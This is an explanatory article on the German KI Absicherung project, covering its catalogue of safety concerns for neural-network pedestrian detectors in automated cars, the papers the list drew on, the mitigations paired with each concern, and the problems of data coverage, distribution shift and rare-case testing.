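# The KI Absicherung catalogue of safety concerns for deep neural networks in pedestrian detection

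## What was KI Absicherung, and what is a safety concern?

KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") was a German research project on how to argue that a neural network in a self-driving car is safe. It ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Carmakers, suppliers, technology firms and research institutes worked together on one example, pedestrian detection, and built much of that work around a list of "DNN-specific safety concerns". A deep neural network (DNN) is a many-layered model that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. A safety concern is anything that can make such a network unsafe or prevent engineers from judging whether it is safe.

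### The consortium and its aim

Volkswagen led the project, with the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) as deputy leader and scientific coordinator. The budget was 41 million euros, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, and the federal economics ministry paid 19.2 million of it. The same page lists 24 partners: four carmakers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel), five suppliers (including Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF), seven technology providers and eight research institutes.

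Other sources give different partner counts. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Absicherung* (2020), a press release from the project's first year, lists 25. It came out before three of those firms dropped off the list and two new members joined. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, a page by another Fraunhofer institute in the consortium, gives 28. That figure probably includes outside contractors, since Bär's *KI Absicherung*, a participant's summary, counts 24 partners and four external ones.

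The partners wanted to agree on a method, not build a finished product. Volkswagen described the aim as developing methods for safeguarding AI functions in automated driving and an argument for one safeguarded function, and the engineering firm umlaut repeats this wording in its final report. The partners would then talk with standards bodies and certifiers to help the industry move towards a consensus on testing. *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the final report of the supplier Valeo, describes the hope of turning a "black box" into an ever lighter "grey box" so that experts could better estimate the remaining risk. The project brought together specialists in AI algorithms, 3D animation and functional safety who had previously had little to do with one another. Of the 147 planned results, 81 were documents and 11 were neural networks.

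KI Absicherung also had a narrower scope than "safe self-driving". It covered only a single AI function in an automated vehicle, while a related family of projects dealt with validating the vehicle's whole chain of functions.

The argument the partners wanted has a standard form in safety engineering, called an assurance case or safety case. In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a talk given at Continental, Schwalbe (2023) defines it as a documented set of evidence that supports a convincing and sound argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers often draw such a case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main safety claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom. For example, the top claim might be that the car does not hit pedestrians at a junction, a sub-claim that the detector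 finds every relevant pedestrian, and the evidence a set of test results. The terms in such claims need agreed meanings. Nagel reports that the partners used a two-day workshop in December 2019 to work out when a pedestrian counts as "relevant".

### The test function

Pedestrians were an obvious choice because, Nagel writes, they and riders of two-wheelers are by far the largest group of people killed in road traffic. Carmakers had also been building prototype detectors since the 1990s. Driver assistance systems already on sale can warn a driver about a person in the road, but a self-driving car has to meet much higher demands because there may be no driver to catch its mistakes.

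The basic task was to find the people in a single frame, meaning one camera image or one sweep of a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, a typical detector of this kind returns a box that marks each object's position, a category such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence value for the category.

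The partners built several variants. Hüger (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a talk by a Volkswagen engineer, credits them as follows:

- Opel: flat (2D) boxes drawn on the image
- BMW: 3D boxes that place the person in space
- Intel: semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a category
- ZF: instance segmentation, which also separates one person from the next
- Heidelberg University: 3D pose estimation, which recovers the posture of the body

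Valeo also worked on 3D boxes, first from a single camera and then from camera and LiDAR combined. The combined detector found a 2D box in the image and used the laser points to extend it into three dimensions. The choice of variant matters for safety because a box shows where a person is, while a later stage of the software can use posture to predict where that person will go.

Hüger's diagram shows the DNN as one part of a larger system. One module prepares the sensor data, another processes the network's output, and a monitor and a plausibility check are used to detect problems.

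Most of the training and test images were synthetic. A network learns from labels that give the correct answer for each image, and in real recordings people have to draw the labels for pedestrians by hand. Privacy law also restricts filming in European streets, and the most informative scenes, such as a child suddenly appearing in the road, are dangerous to stage. A simulator produces the labels automatically and avoids the privacy and safety problems. Nagel also dismisses proving safety by road testing alone, because an estimated 240 million test kilometres would be needed after every change to the system.

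However, a synthetic image that looks realistic to a person may still differ from a photograph in its pixel statistics, and a network responds to those statistics. A good result on rendered pedestrians therefore counts as evidence about real ones only after somebody has shown that the two kinds of data are similar enough. Showing this is hard, which limits what the project's own test results can prove about real traffic.

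Engineers also have to state where any claim about the detector applies. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, weather, time and traffic conditions in which a driving system's makers intend it to work. Fraunhofer gives example limits for a pedestrian detector: people between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, between 3 and 50 metres from the car, and less than half hidden. Narrower limits make the safety argument easier to support, but they also make the car less useful.

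### Learning from examples, and the gap in the standards

Nobody can write a rule that picks out every pedestrian. People differ in size, clothing and posture, they carry umbrellas and push prams, and each variation changes the pixels. A DNN gets round this by learning from pairs of an image, x, and its label, y. Its layers pass numbers from one to the next, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, step by step, to make this sum as small as possible:

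loss = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of image i. With natural logarithms, an image adds about 0.1 to the loss if this probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Because mistakes add more to the loss, training discourages them.

But the loss is a total over the whole dataset. Suppose that 10 images out of 10,000 show people in heavy snow. If the network has a loss of 2.3 on each of these and 0.1 on each of the others, the snow images make up only about two per cent of the total. Fixing them would barely lower the loss, and the average score will look excellent even though the network does badly on the ten images a safety engineer cares about.

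The network also has no concept of a person. The project's list drew on a Bosch paper, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), which stresses that current methods learn correlations in data, not causal or semantic relationships. Humans break a difficult scene down into light, objects and behaviour, but the network works on pixel values, so its weak points may not be where a human would look for them.

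This fits badly with ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, and concentrates on systematic faults in hardware and software and on random hardware failures, such as a broken memory cell. A pedestrian detector can miss someone even when the chip works and the code does what its programmers intended.

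A second standard, ISO 21448, addresses that case. It appeared in a preliminary version in 2019 and covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a weakness that can make a system perform unsafely under some conditions even though it works as built, as with the missed pedestrian.

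SOTIF only partly fills the gap. Engineers who apply it have to understand the system's limits and the conditions that expose them, which is difficult with a DNN. Nagel considers its analyses of limited use for AI functions, and the 2019 version sufficient only up to SAE Level 2, where a human driver still has to supervise. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) objects that the standard supplies a high-level method but leaves open how to carry it out and what evidence to construct. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, of Valeo and Volkswagen, had similarly found large parts of traditional safety processes insufficient or not fully applicable to perception by DNNs. Engineers lacked a link between the general demand to know a system's insufficiencies and the particular ways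 in which a neural network goes wrong, and the list of safety concerns was an attempt to supply it.

### From concern to hazard

Willers and colleagues define safety concerns as "underlying issues which may negatively affect the safety of a system". They distinguish concerns that directly cause a functional insufficiency from those describing a black-box-like property that makes the system's safety hard to assess.

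Concerns that are the root cause of an insufficiency come from how DNNs learn. The true relation between all possible street images and their correct labels is unknown, so the network must approximate it from a finite dataset. Wherever the approximation is too poor, the output is wrong. Willers and colleagues trace the path from concern to wrong output, and Schwalbe extends it to the hazard, using snow as her example. For a car with an automated emergency brake, the chain is as follows.

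The concern is that the development data do not match real streets, because the dataset contains very few winter scenes. The resulting functional insufficiency is that the network generalises poorly to people in falling snow. Every car with this network has the weakness from its first day on the road, but nobody notices it during the summer. A triggering condition (the 2020 paper calls it a "triggering event") is a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into an error. Here it is snowfall while a person in a pale coat crosses the road. The detector produces a false negative, meaning that it draws no box where there is a person. The brake therefore receives no signal and does not engage, which Schwalbe classes as an unsafe control action. The hazard is a car that keeps moving towards a pedestrian.

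The insufficiency and the snow cause harm only in combination. A network that has learned winter scenes well copes with the snowfall. The weak network does no harm when there is no snow, so counting errors on a fair-weather test set can miss the problem entirely. In the slide, Schwalbe therefore calls for treating all possible combinations. This is difficult because fog, glare, odd postures and dirty lenses can each expose a different weakness, or several at once.

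A wrong output does not always lead to a hazard, either. According to Hüger's overview, the driving software runs at 20 cycles a second. At 50 km/h a car covers about 70 centimetres in one cycle, and tracking software can bridge a single missed detection by assuming that people do not disappear within milliseconds. That assumption no longer helps if the detector misses the same person in several consecutive frames. The project's single-frame detector therefore provides evidence about wrong outputs, but whether a wrong output leads to a hazard depends on the rest of the vehicle.

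Engineers can break the chain in more than one place. They can add winter images to the training data, exclude snowfall from the ODD, fit a monitor that recognises unfamiliar input, or rely on a second sensor.

The black-box kind of concern fits this chain less well. A DNN converts an image into points in a high-dimensional space and divides that space into regions, most of which have no meaning a person could name. After the accident in the snow, the engineers may be unable to say whether the network failed because of the snowflakes, the pale coat or something in the background. Fault tree analysis, a standard technique that works backwards from a failure to its causes, is therefore hard to apply. But the opacity did not cause the failure. An excellent detector could be just as opaque, and its makers would still struggle to show that it was excellent. Work on such a concern mainly improves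 the assurance case and may leave the error rate unchanged.

The project adopted the 2020 definition almost word for word, except that Hüger restricts it to issues of "DNN-based perception". The phrase "may negatively affect" makes the definition broad enough for Schwalbe to include networks that use too much memory or power.

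## How was the list drawn up, and what was each concern paired with?

The consortium built its list from papers its own members published in 2020, and Hüger names three as the basis. The Bosch paper by Willers and colleagues lists nine safety concerns and ten mitigations. The strategy paper by Sämann and colleagues at Valeo and Volkswagen sorts the weaknesses of DNNs into five kinds and traces how they lead to a failure. Continental led the third, *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020), which deals with the form of the safety argument.

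Some of the same people contributed to several of these papers, so where the lists agree, the agreement reflects a view shared by a small circle of engineers rather than confirmation from separate investigations. Timo Sämann and Shervin Raafatnia, who is one of the four Bosch authors, both helped to write the Continental paper. Sämann and colleagues thank two more of the Bosch authors for discussions. Peter Schlicht, who wrote the strategy paper with Sämann, reviewed the Bosch paper.

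The project ran until mid-2022, so the partners had their source lists before they had most of their experimental results. They used the list to guide the experiments and did not derive it from the results.

### Nine concerns from Bosch

Willers and colleagues thought most earlier papers on safety in deep learning were too high-level, and they wanted to describe the problems in technical detail. Five of their nine concerns are about data, three are about the network's behaviour, and one is about how engineers score it.

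The Bosch paper does not say that its nine concerns came from a systematic literature search or a hazard analysis. A hazard analysis would have been an obvious method for safety engineers to use. In a HAZOP study, for instance, a team goes through a design with guide words such as "more", "less" or "none" and asks what each deviation would cause. The paper cites work on HAZOP, including a version for computer vision, but does not say that its list came from such a study.

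It also cites *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler et al., 2019), which used a more formal method called a mapping study, a kind of review in which researchers search the literature by a stated procedure and sort what they find. Other researchers can repeat such a search and see what it missed, which they cannot do with the nine concerns because those apparently rest on the engineers' experience and reading.

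Individual concerns still have good support. For example, Willers and colleagues cite experiments on networks with badly calibrated confidence values and on networks that misidentify familiar objects in strange poses. But these experiments cannot show that nine is the right number of concerns, and the project soon added more.

### Five insufficiencies from Valeo and Volkswagen

Sämann and colleagues started from the network's place in the car. They asked what can go wrong with its input, its inner workings, its output and its demand for computing power, and arrived at five "DNN insufficiencies":

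- Lack of generalisation: accuracy drops when the input differs in its distribution from the training data.
- Lack of robustness: accuracy drops when something disturbs the input, such as dirt or a squashed insect on the lens.
- Lack of explainability: nobody can say rigorously which features or rules led to a decision.
- Lack of plausibility: the output contradicts common sense, for example a pedestrian of a physically impossible size.
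- Lack of efficiency: the network needs too much time, memory or computation.

Efficiency is on the list, and it affects safety because a car must run many functions on limited hardware. A detector that uses up the available computing power leaves none for a second network to check it.

The paper divides the reasons for these weaknesses into inherited and acquired, by analogy with nature and nurture. Inherited reasons come from the principles on which current AI works. Sämann and colleagues doubt that these principles can reproduce common sense, and they expect little short-term success from research into alternatives, so they take the inherited reasons as given. Acquired reasons come from the decisions engineers make during development when they specify the ODD and the data, choose the network's architecture, train the network and post-process its output. They count architecture as acquired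 because they think all architectures share the same underlying principles. The distinction helps direct effort to the decisions that a developer can change.

Together, the two kinds of reason produce an insufficiency. The rest of the chain resembles the Bosch one, but it separates errors from failures. An error is a measurable malfunction of the network, such as a missed pedestrian, a wrong position, an unreliable confidence value or an output that comes too late. An error that is critical in the situation leads to a failure, a malfunction of the whole driving system.

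Suppose a team trains a detector only on streets in European-looking cities. This choice of data is an acquired reason, and poor generalisation to Asian cities is the resulting insufficiency. In an Asian city, the network might make the error of mistaking an unfamiliar street sign for a person. The error becomes a failure if the car brakes hard unnecessarily, but a LiDAR check could prevent this by rejecting the false pedestrian. Sämann and colleagues therefore assign safety mechanisms inside the AI module to reduce the insufficiencies, and those at system level to limit the effects of the remaining errors.

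Sämann and colleagues claim that their five categories cover DNN insufficiencies comprehensively. Sorting by location does make it hard to think of a weakness that fits nowhere, but the categories are too broad for testers to work with. Lack of generalisation alone includes new weather, foreign cities, changes in pedestrians' clothing and a different camera angle. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. A different lens falls under generalisation and a dirty lens under robustness, although both change the pixels that reach the network. They also caution against treating the paper as a comprehensive strategy ready for industrial use.

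The paper then lists possible mechanisms for seven stages: network design, data preparation, training, post-processing, testing, monitoring on the road, and maintenance. Some descriptions indicate what the mechanism is meant to improve. Adversarial training, for example, adds deliberately misleading images to the training set to improve robustness. The paper recommends no mechanism for objects that change their appearance over the years. It also leaves a systematic link between mechanisms and insufficiencies to future work, whereas the Bosch paper supplied one for its own nine concerns.

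### From the papers to a project list

Nagel gives a partial record of how the consortium combined the material. By the end of 2019, several partners, mainly Valeo, had drawn a graph of key performance indicators that filled about 16 A4 pages. The strategy paper describes the graph's main points in words. By June 2020, the graph had gained a GSN structure and a modified list of DNN insufficiencies, which the Continental paper describes. Over the next six months, Valeo reviewed documents and joined discussions about the insufficiencies.

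Nagel's entries on this work do not give a rule for including a concern or mention any that the partners rejected. Hüger names the source papers but does not explain how the partners merged them. It is therefore unclear who made the final selection, and on what grounds.

It is also uncertain how authoritative the final list is. The twelve-concern version comes from the talk Schwalbe gave at Continental in May 2023, nearly a year after the project ended. Her slides cite the project's website and the Bosch paper, and her chain from concern to hazard closely follows Hüger's, so the twelve are good evidence of what the consortium used. But the talk was not an official project result, and the wording may be her own.

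The table sets the lists side by side. The last column gives the closest of the five insufficiencies, where there is one.

| The 2020 list | Schwalbe's 2023 version | Her group | Closest insufficiency in Sämann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-1: data distribution is a poor approximation of the real world | Representativity | Data | Generalisation |
| SC-2: distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time | Data | Generalisation |
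| SC-3: incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensible behaviour | AI specifics | Explainability |
| SC-4: unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Data | None |
| SC-5: unreliable confidence information | Unreliable confidence information | AI specifics | Plausibility |
| SC-6: brittleness | Brittleness | AI specifics | Robustness |
| SC-7: inadequate separation of test and training data | Train/test data separation | Data | None |
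| SC-8: dependence on labelling quality | Labelling quality | Data | None |
| SC-9: insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-relevant metric | Metrics | None |
| None | Insufficient plausibility | AI specifics | Plausibility |
| None | Lack of algorithmic efficiency | Others | Efficiency |
| None | Inadequate ODD specification | Data | None |

The catalogue keeps all nine Bosch concerns, with small changes of wording, and adds three. Two of the additions, insufficient plausibility and lack of algorithmic efficiency, match terms in the strategy paper. The third, inadequate ODD specification, also has a counterpart there, but Sämann and colleagues treat it as an acquired reason, not an insufficiency. If engineers forget to include tunnels in the ODD, nobody will collect tunnel images or test on them.

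The plausibility concern also became narrower. Sämann and colleagues had included misleading confidence values in it, but the twelve-item version lists confidence as a separate concern. The split is useful because the two problems need different checks. A size check can flag a box around a four-metre-tall pedestrian as implausible, whatever its confidence value, but it can't detect excessive confidence in a box of ordinary size.

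Generalisation, by contrast, was removed from the list. Hüger and Schwalbe both treat "insufficient generalization capability" as the functional insufficiency that the concerns cause. This makes sense for unrepresentative data, which directly cause poor generalisation. It makes less sense for algorithmic efficiency, because a network can generalise very well and still produce its output too late for the car to brake. Willers and colleagues had built the scheme around wrong outputs and black-box behaviour, and the partners extended it beyond these by adding efficiency.

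Hüger groups the project's concerns by whether they relate to data, the characteristics of DNNs, or metrics. Schwalbe uses nearly the same groups, but calls the second "AI specifics" and adds a fourth, "others", which contains only efficiency. Six of her twelve concerns fall under data, four under AI specifics, and one each under metrics and others. The data concerns involve things that engineers specify, collect or label, and can work on without changing the network's architecture. The grouping is only a rough guide to causes. Schwalbe puts unknown behaviour in rare critical situations under data, presumably because such scenes are scarce in any dataset, but testing with those scenes would test the network.

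Bosch engineers continued to revise the original list separately. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version. Two of the original list's four authors, Stephanie Abrecht and Raafatnia, also worked on this version.

### The 2020 pairing

Willers and colleagues set their nine concerns against ten mitigation approaches, MA-1 to MA-10, in a grid with 90 cells. They filled 24 cells, each showing that an approach is relevant to a concern.

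Not all of the 66 empty cells are gaps, since better labelling rules, for example, would not be expected to show engineers why a network made a decision. The distribution of the 24 pairs is more informative. Four concerns have only one mitigation each, while the other five share the remaining 20 pairs, an average of four each. For each of those four concerns, the safety argument depends on a single approach, and the grid has no substitute if it fails. Safety engineers usually prefer several independent safeguards for this reason.

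However, the number of mitigations listed for a concern is a poor guide to how well a team can deal with it. A team can largely keep training images out of its test set by writing a rule and checking that everyone follows it. But making a large network comprehensible is an open research problem, and several partial methods may achieve less than one good rule. The grid records which mitigations are relevant to a concern, not how much they help, so the partners still had to find that out by experiment.

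Reliable confidence output, MA-2, is paired with five of the nine concerns. It is useful for many kinds of error because the car can slow down or rely on another sensor whenever the network's confidence is low, whether the cause is snow, an unusual pose or a new type of vehicle. This requires the network to report low confidence whenever it is likely to be wrong.

But this also means the five pairs can fail together, because they all assume that the DNN's confidence information is reliable. SC-5 is the concern that it is not, and Sämann and colleagues report that modern networks tend to be overconfident and sometimes assign high confidence to false predictions. An engineer who has not solved that problem cannot count on MA-2 for the other concerns either.

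### Adding metrics and mechanisms

Beyond the grid, the project also asked for measurements. A project announcement on idw, a German science news service, describes a method that identifies weaknesses in AI functions, makes them measurable and mitigates them. It also credits the project with an industry consensus on the method for building a safety argument, but this does not show that the industry agreed on a particular list of concerns.

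Hüger illustrates the method with brittleness. The partners first turned the concern into a requirement that the detector perform well under reasonable disturbances. They defined "reasonable" using the ODD, data analysis and sensor specifications. The metric was performance on corrupted images. Candidate methods included AugMix, which mixes altered versions of the training images, and a filter that cleans images before they reach the network. The evidence was each method's effect on this metric. Unlike a filled cell in the 2020 grid, this sequence includes a definition of success and a way to test whether a mitigation achieves it. For unreliable confidence information, Hüger gives the method as Monte Carlo dropout, which compares the outputs of many random variations of a network.

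Sämann and colleagues had already proposed four kinds of metric. Prediction quality metrics compare the output with the correct label. For boxes, a common one is intersection over union:

IoU = area of overlap ÷ area of union

Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network places a box of the same size 10 pixels too far right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and the union is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Efficiency metrics measure running time, memory and the number of operations. Data metrics measure properties of a dataset, such as how much of the ODD it covers. Safety metrics, as the paper uses the term, draw on the network's internal structure, for example through maps of the image areas that influenced a decision.

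These four kinds of metric were not equally mature. Engineers had used IoU and similar scores for years, but Sämann and colleagues knew of no solid way to measure how densely a dataset covers the ODD, and they considered safety metrics hardly researched. Six of the twelve concerns in Schwalbe's version fell under data, so the lack of good data metrics was a serious obstacle to the project's plan.

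Nagel reports that the partners also discussed using k-fold cross-validation in their benchmark to judge how far to trust a measured improvement. In this method, engineers divide the data into k parts and train the network k times, holding back a different part for testing each time. The spread of the results shows how much a score depends on the split. The partners decided against the method because of the extra computing time.

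One of Valeo's own experiments shows why a single training run is not enough to judge a mechanism. The company trained three semantic segmentation networks with the same procedure and data. Their mean IoU scores on BDD100k, a dataset of real street scenes, were 56.6, 57.7 and 57.7 per cent. Combining the three networks raised the score to 59.1 per cent, 1.4 points above the best single network. Since scores differed by about 1.1 percentage points under identical training, a mechanism that improves a single run by one point may have had no effect, and only repeated runs can show whether it did.

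The number of methods grew quickly, and by September 2021, according to Hüger, the partners were developing and evaluating about 80 mechanisms. Coverage of the concerns did not necessarily grow in proportion, because the ten Bosch approaches of 2020 are broad and many specific techniques can fit under one of them. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, is one of the 80 mechanisms and one possible way to achieve the reliable confidence output of MA-2. The total also does not show whether the new mechanisms addressed concerns that had only one mitigation or those that already had many.

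The project organised this work by how a method interacts with the network rather than by concern. One class of methods changes the network, another looks inside it without changing its function, and another examines it from outside. A further class combines these approaches. Nagel compares the classes to medical examinations, some of which observe a patient from outside while others intervene in the body. The engineering firm umlaut worked on methods that look inside the network. It developed heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a decision, and tried to make them fast enough to detect anomalies while the car is driving. This division let partners work on what they knew best, but somebody then had to connect the methods to the concerns.

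A literature survey by the consortium helped with that connection. According to Nagel, the partners began by sorting the research into topics, merging this classification with the graph of performance indicators and dividing the topics among themselves. Valeo wrote parts on consistency over time, safety metrics and networks that perform several tasks at once. The survey covers dataset preparation, robustness, explainability, uncertainty, redundancy, formal verification, network architecture and compression. It counts a method as a safety mechanism only if the method feasibly addresses at least one safety concern, and it uses safety metrics to judge how well the method works. It concludes that most mechanisms target only one insufficiency, so a complete safety argument will usually need many of them.

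The survey also found gaps in earlier work. Researchers had tested methods for recognising unfamiliar input mostly on image classification, where the network gives one answer for the whole picture. There was little work on semantic segmentation and no extensive research on object detection, which a car needs to find pedestrians. Most studies of active learning, in which the system picks out the images most worth labelling, were academic, and it was unclear whether human labellers could work with the selected image sections in practice. A published success with either method is weak evidence that it will work for a pedestrian detector until someone repeats the result on one.

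A second camera network added for redundancy may miss the same pedestrian as the first. Related research found that networks trained for the same vision task tend to make mistakes on the same images, even when their training data and designs are independent. Using a different type of sensor reduces this problem only to some extent.

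## What can go wrong in the data, and what was proposed against it?

Six of the project's twelve concerns are about data. Engineers can describe the car's surroundings badly, collect the wrong images, label them carelessly or test the network on images that are effectively part of its training data. The world can also change after the car goes on sale. Some of the remedies conflict, because adding many emergencies to a dataset makes it less representative of ordinary traffic, where they are rare.

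### Unrepresentative data

SC-1, the first concern on the Bosch list, is that the development data approximate the real world poorly. A DNN learns from examples, so it has little to learn from where examples are sparse. Bosch engineers later divided SC-1 into several concerns.

The project found this problem in its own images. Engineers at Intel, one of the partners, mapped where pedestrians stood relative to the camera in two datasets. In Cityscapes, a collection of real European street scenes, most people were to the left or right of the street, but their positions varied a fair amount. In the project's third batch of synthetic images, they clustered in narrow bands along the pavements. The engineers then gave a segmentation network trained on that batch three versions of a scene with a pedestrian, and each time it labelled the ground under the person as pavement. They suspected that the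 training data contained too few people on the road, which is where a car most needs to recognise them. Three images are only weak evidence, but the map is a useful measurement. A team can make one for any factor it can count and compare it with real traffic.

Such counts use human categories like weather, clothing and road type, which do not determine an image's pixels. Describing a scene by ten factors with five possible values each gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues calculate in *CV-HAZOP* that a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ forms. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, but "a woman in a dark coat on a wet city street" still fits an enormous number of pixel patterns, which vary with the fabric, lens, sensor and image-processing software. Two datasets can therefore have the same share of rain and dark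 coats and still give a network very different inputs.

Willers and colleagues propose a two-step data acquisition strategy, MA-1. In the first step, engineers list the important factors in the ODD, including less obvious ones such as small differences in camera mounting. They decide how to collect and select images, then check that the planned variations appear in the data as often as intended.

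In the second step, engineers look for gaps in the set of raw images. They can use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Similar images tend to get similar numbers, so engineers can sample this compressed space to look for kinds of image they have too few of.

The autoencoder in the second step learns from images that the team has already collected, so it can reveal a sparse region but not something that is missing altogether. It may also lose a small, distant pedestrian during compression, because road and sky fill most of the picture. Abrecht and colleagues therefore want teams to use the ODD to decide where and when to record, and to make varied real recordings that capture random details nobody specified. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 requires datasets that approximate the real world well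 but gives little practical guidance on how to collect them.

### Gaps in the ODD specification

The first step of MA-1 is limited by the team's description of the ODD. If the description covers only people who stand, walk and run, nobody will set out to record a man crouching to tie his shoe.

More effort in specifying the operational design domain (ODD) helps only up to a point. A description of a junction for route planning needs to cover lanes, signs and road users. A camera-based detector also depends on lighting, colours and textures, and Abrecht and colleagues argue that the possible combinations become practically infinite as the description approaches the level of pixels. Every ODD specification therefore has to stop above that level.

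According to Nagel, Valeo developed an ontology for pedestrian detection at junctions. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the things in a scene and the relations between them. A team can use it to calculate a dataset's coverage, for instance as the share of specified combinations that appear in at least one image. But if the specification omits crouching people, a dataset can reach 100 per cent coverage without containing any.

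A HAZOP study is a systematic way to look for such omissions. Zendel and colleagues applied it to computer vision in general. They modelled the path of information from light sources, through the air and off objects, to the camera and the algorithm. They described the parts of this model with 52 parameters and combined each with 17 guide words. For example, applying "less" to the camera's exposure suggests an image too dark to show detail, while "part of" suggests a person half hidden behind a van.

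Working through the 884 combinations took a year and produced a public checklist of 947 hazards. The paper and the checklist are both called *CV-HAZOP*. By the time of a later dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, the checklist had over 1,000 entries.

Six experts tried the checklist on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two camera images. They considered 289 of the entries relevant and found 76 of these hazards, about 26 per cent, in KITTI, a dataset of real street scenes. Across six algorithms and three datasets, the error rate in the areas that the experts marked was between 1.05 and 2.23 times that of the whole image. Random boxes of the same size had error rates close to the overall average, so the difference did not come from looking at smaller areas.

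This is good evidence that the experts could recognise scenes that are difficult for stereo vision, but nobody in the trial tested a pedestrian detector. KITTI also had reference distances for fewer than half of its pixels, which weakens the street results in particular. A checklist for pedestrian detection would need its own trial and would still contain only hazards that experts can think of.

### Changes after release

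SC-2 is the concern that the input distribution shifts over time, as sensors age or as seasons, fashions and vehicles change. These shifts make even a complete specification outdated.

Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets. A detector trained on such a dataset will generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. This is nearly right, but the error matters when other software predicts the person's path, because in two seconds someone on foot covers about 3 metres and a scooter at 20 km/h covers about 11.

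Engineers can measure a shift by comparing recent images from the road with the development data, using either counts of known factors or the compressed representations described above. A car can also treat low confidence as a warning that the input is unfamiliar.

Willers and colleagues propose continuous learning and updating (MA-10). The car or another mechanism recognises new and useful data and sends them to a data centre. Engineers train and validate a new version of the network there, then install it in the cars over the air or in a workshop. Willers and colleagues do not want the network to retrain itself on the road, because a car has little computing power for checking the new version and few or no correct labels to learn from.

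Offline updating always comes after the change. Some cars have to encounter scooters before anyone can collect images of them, and a network that classifies every rider as a pedestrian with high confidence may never trigger an alarm. Each update also produces a different network. Training on scooters may have made it worse at recognising familiar pedestrians, so the team has to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

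### Rare critical situations

SC-4 concerns the network's behavior in rare but dangerous situations. Each is unlikely, but there are so many that a large fleet will keep encountering some. For example, a child might run out from behind a bus in low sun, or a person in a costume might fall in front of the car.

A simple calculation shows why waiting for these cases is impractical. It is an illustration, not a result from the project. Suppose that a detector misses people in a certain kind of situation with an unknown probability p. If the trials are independent, the probability that it makes no mistake in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, comes from setting this to 0.05:

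(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for small p

To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 independent cases with no misses. If there is one miss, it needs about 47,000. If the situation arises once every 10,000 kilometres, collecting 30,000 cases would take 300 million kilometres of driving.

Video seems to offer a shortcut. At 20 frames a second, a pedestrian who is visible for five seconds appears in 100 frames, so only 300 pedestrians would give 30,000 images. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat against almost the same background. If the detector finds her in one frame, it will probably find her in the next, and the second success adds little information. A standard approximation corrects for this:

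effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per pedestrian, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same pedestrian. If ρ is 0, the effective sample size is all 30,000 frames, and the bound on the miss rate is 1 in 10,000. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is 300, the number of pedestrians, and the bound is 1 in 100. Even if ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 594, and the bound is roughly 1 in 200.

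Willers and colleagues propose two kinds of testing. Targeted testing, MA-5a, uses critical cases that engineers already know or can predict, such as those in the CV-HAZOP checklist. Random field testing, MA-5b, is for unforeseen problems, which testers can only find by chance. Targeted tests can provide many examples of a danger that is rare in field tests, but only field tests reflect how often dangers really occur.

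Combining the results in one score would be misleading. Suppose that a detector misses 1 per cent of people on foot and 20 per cent of wheelchair users, who make up 0.5 per cent of the people it meets. Its overall miss rate on the road is about 1.1 per cent, which hides how often it misses wheelchair users. In a test set where half the people use wheelchairs, the rate is 10.5 per cent, far above the average in traffic. Willers and colleagues likewise warn against artificially adding rare cases to the test set used to estimate general performance.

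A separate test set for rare cases solves that problem, but a harder one remains because people choose the cases and may miss the network's weak points. The consortium's literature survey defined a corner case as an input that leads the network to behave unexpectedly or incorrectly. By that definition, engineers can recognise a corner case only after testing it.

In search-based testing, a program looks for these inputs. Intel built VALERIE, a generator of synthetic street scenes, for the project. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes the generator as a way to understand what affects a network's performance. An engineer might vary a person's position from 1.5 to 5.5 metres in one-metre steps. The program renders each version, runs the detector and scores its output. Where the score falls below a threshold, the program can take smaller steps to find the edge of the failure.

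One image took 10 to 15 minutes to render, so a single machine would need roughly 185 to 280 years to render each of the 9.8 million combinations in the earlier example once. A directed search can skip most of them. But it explores only the parameters it is given, and a failure in a rendered scene does not show how often the same failure would happen on the road.

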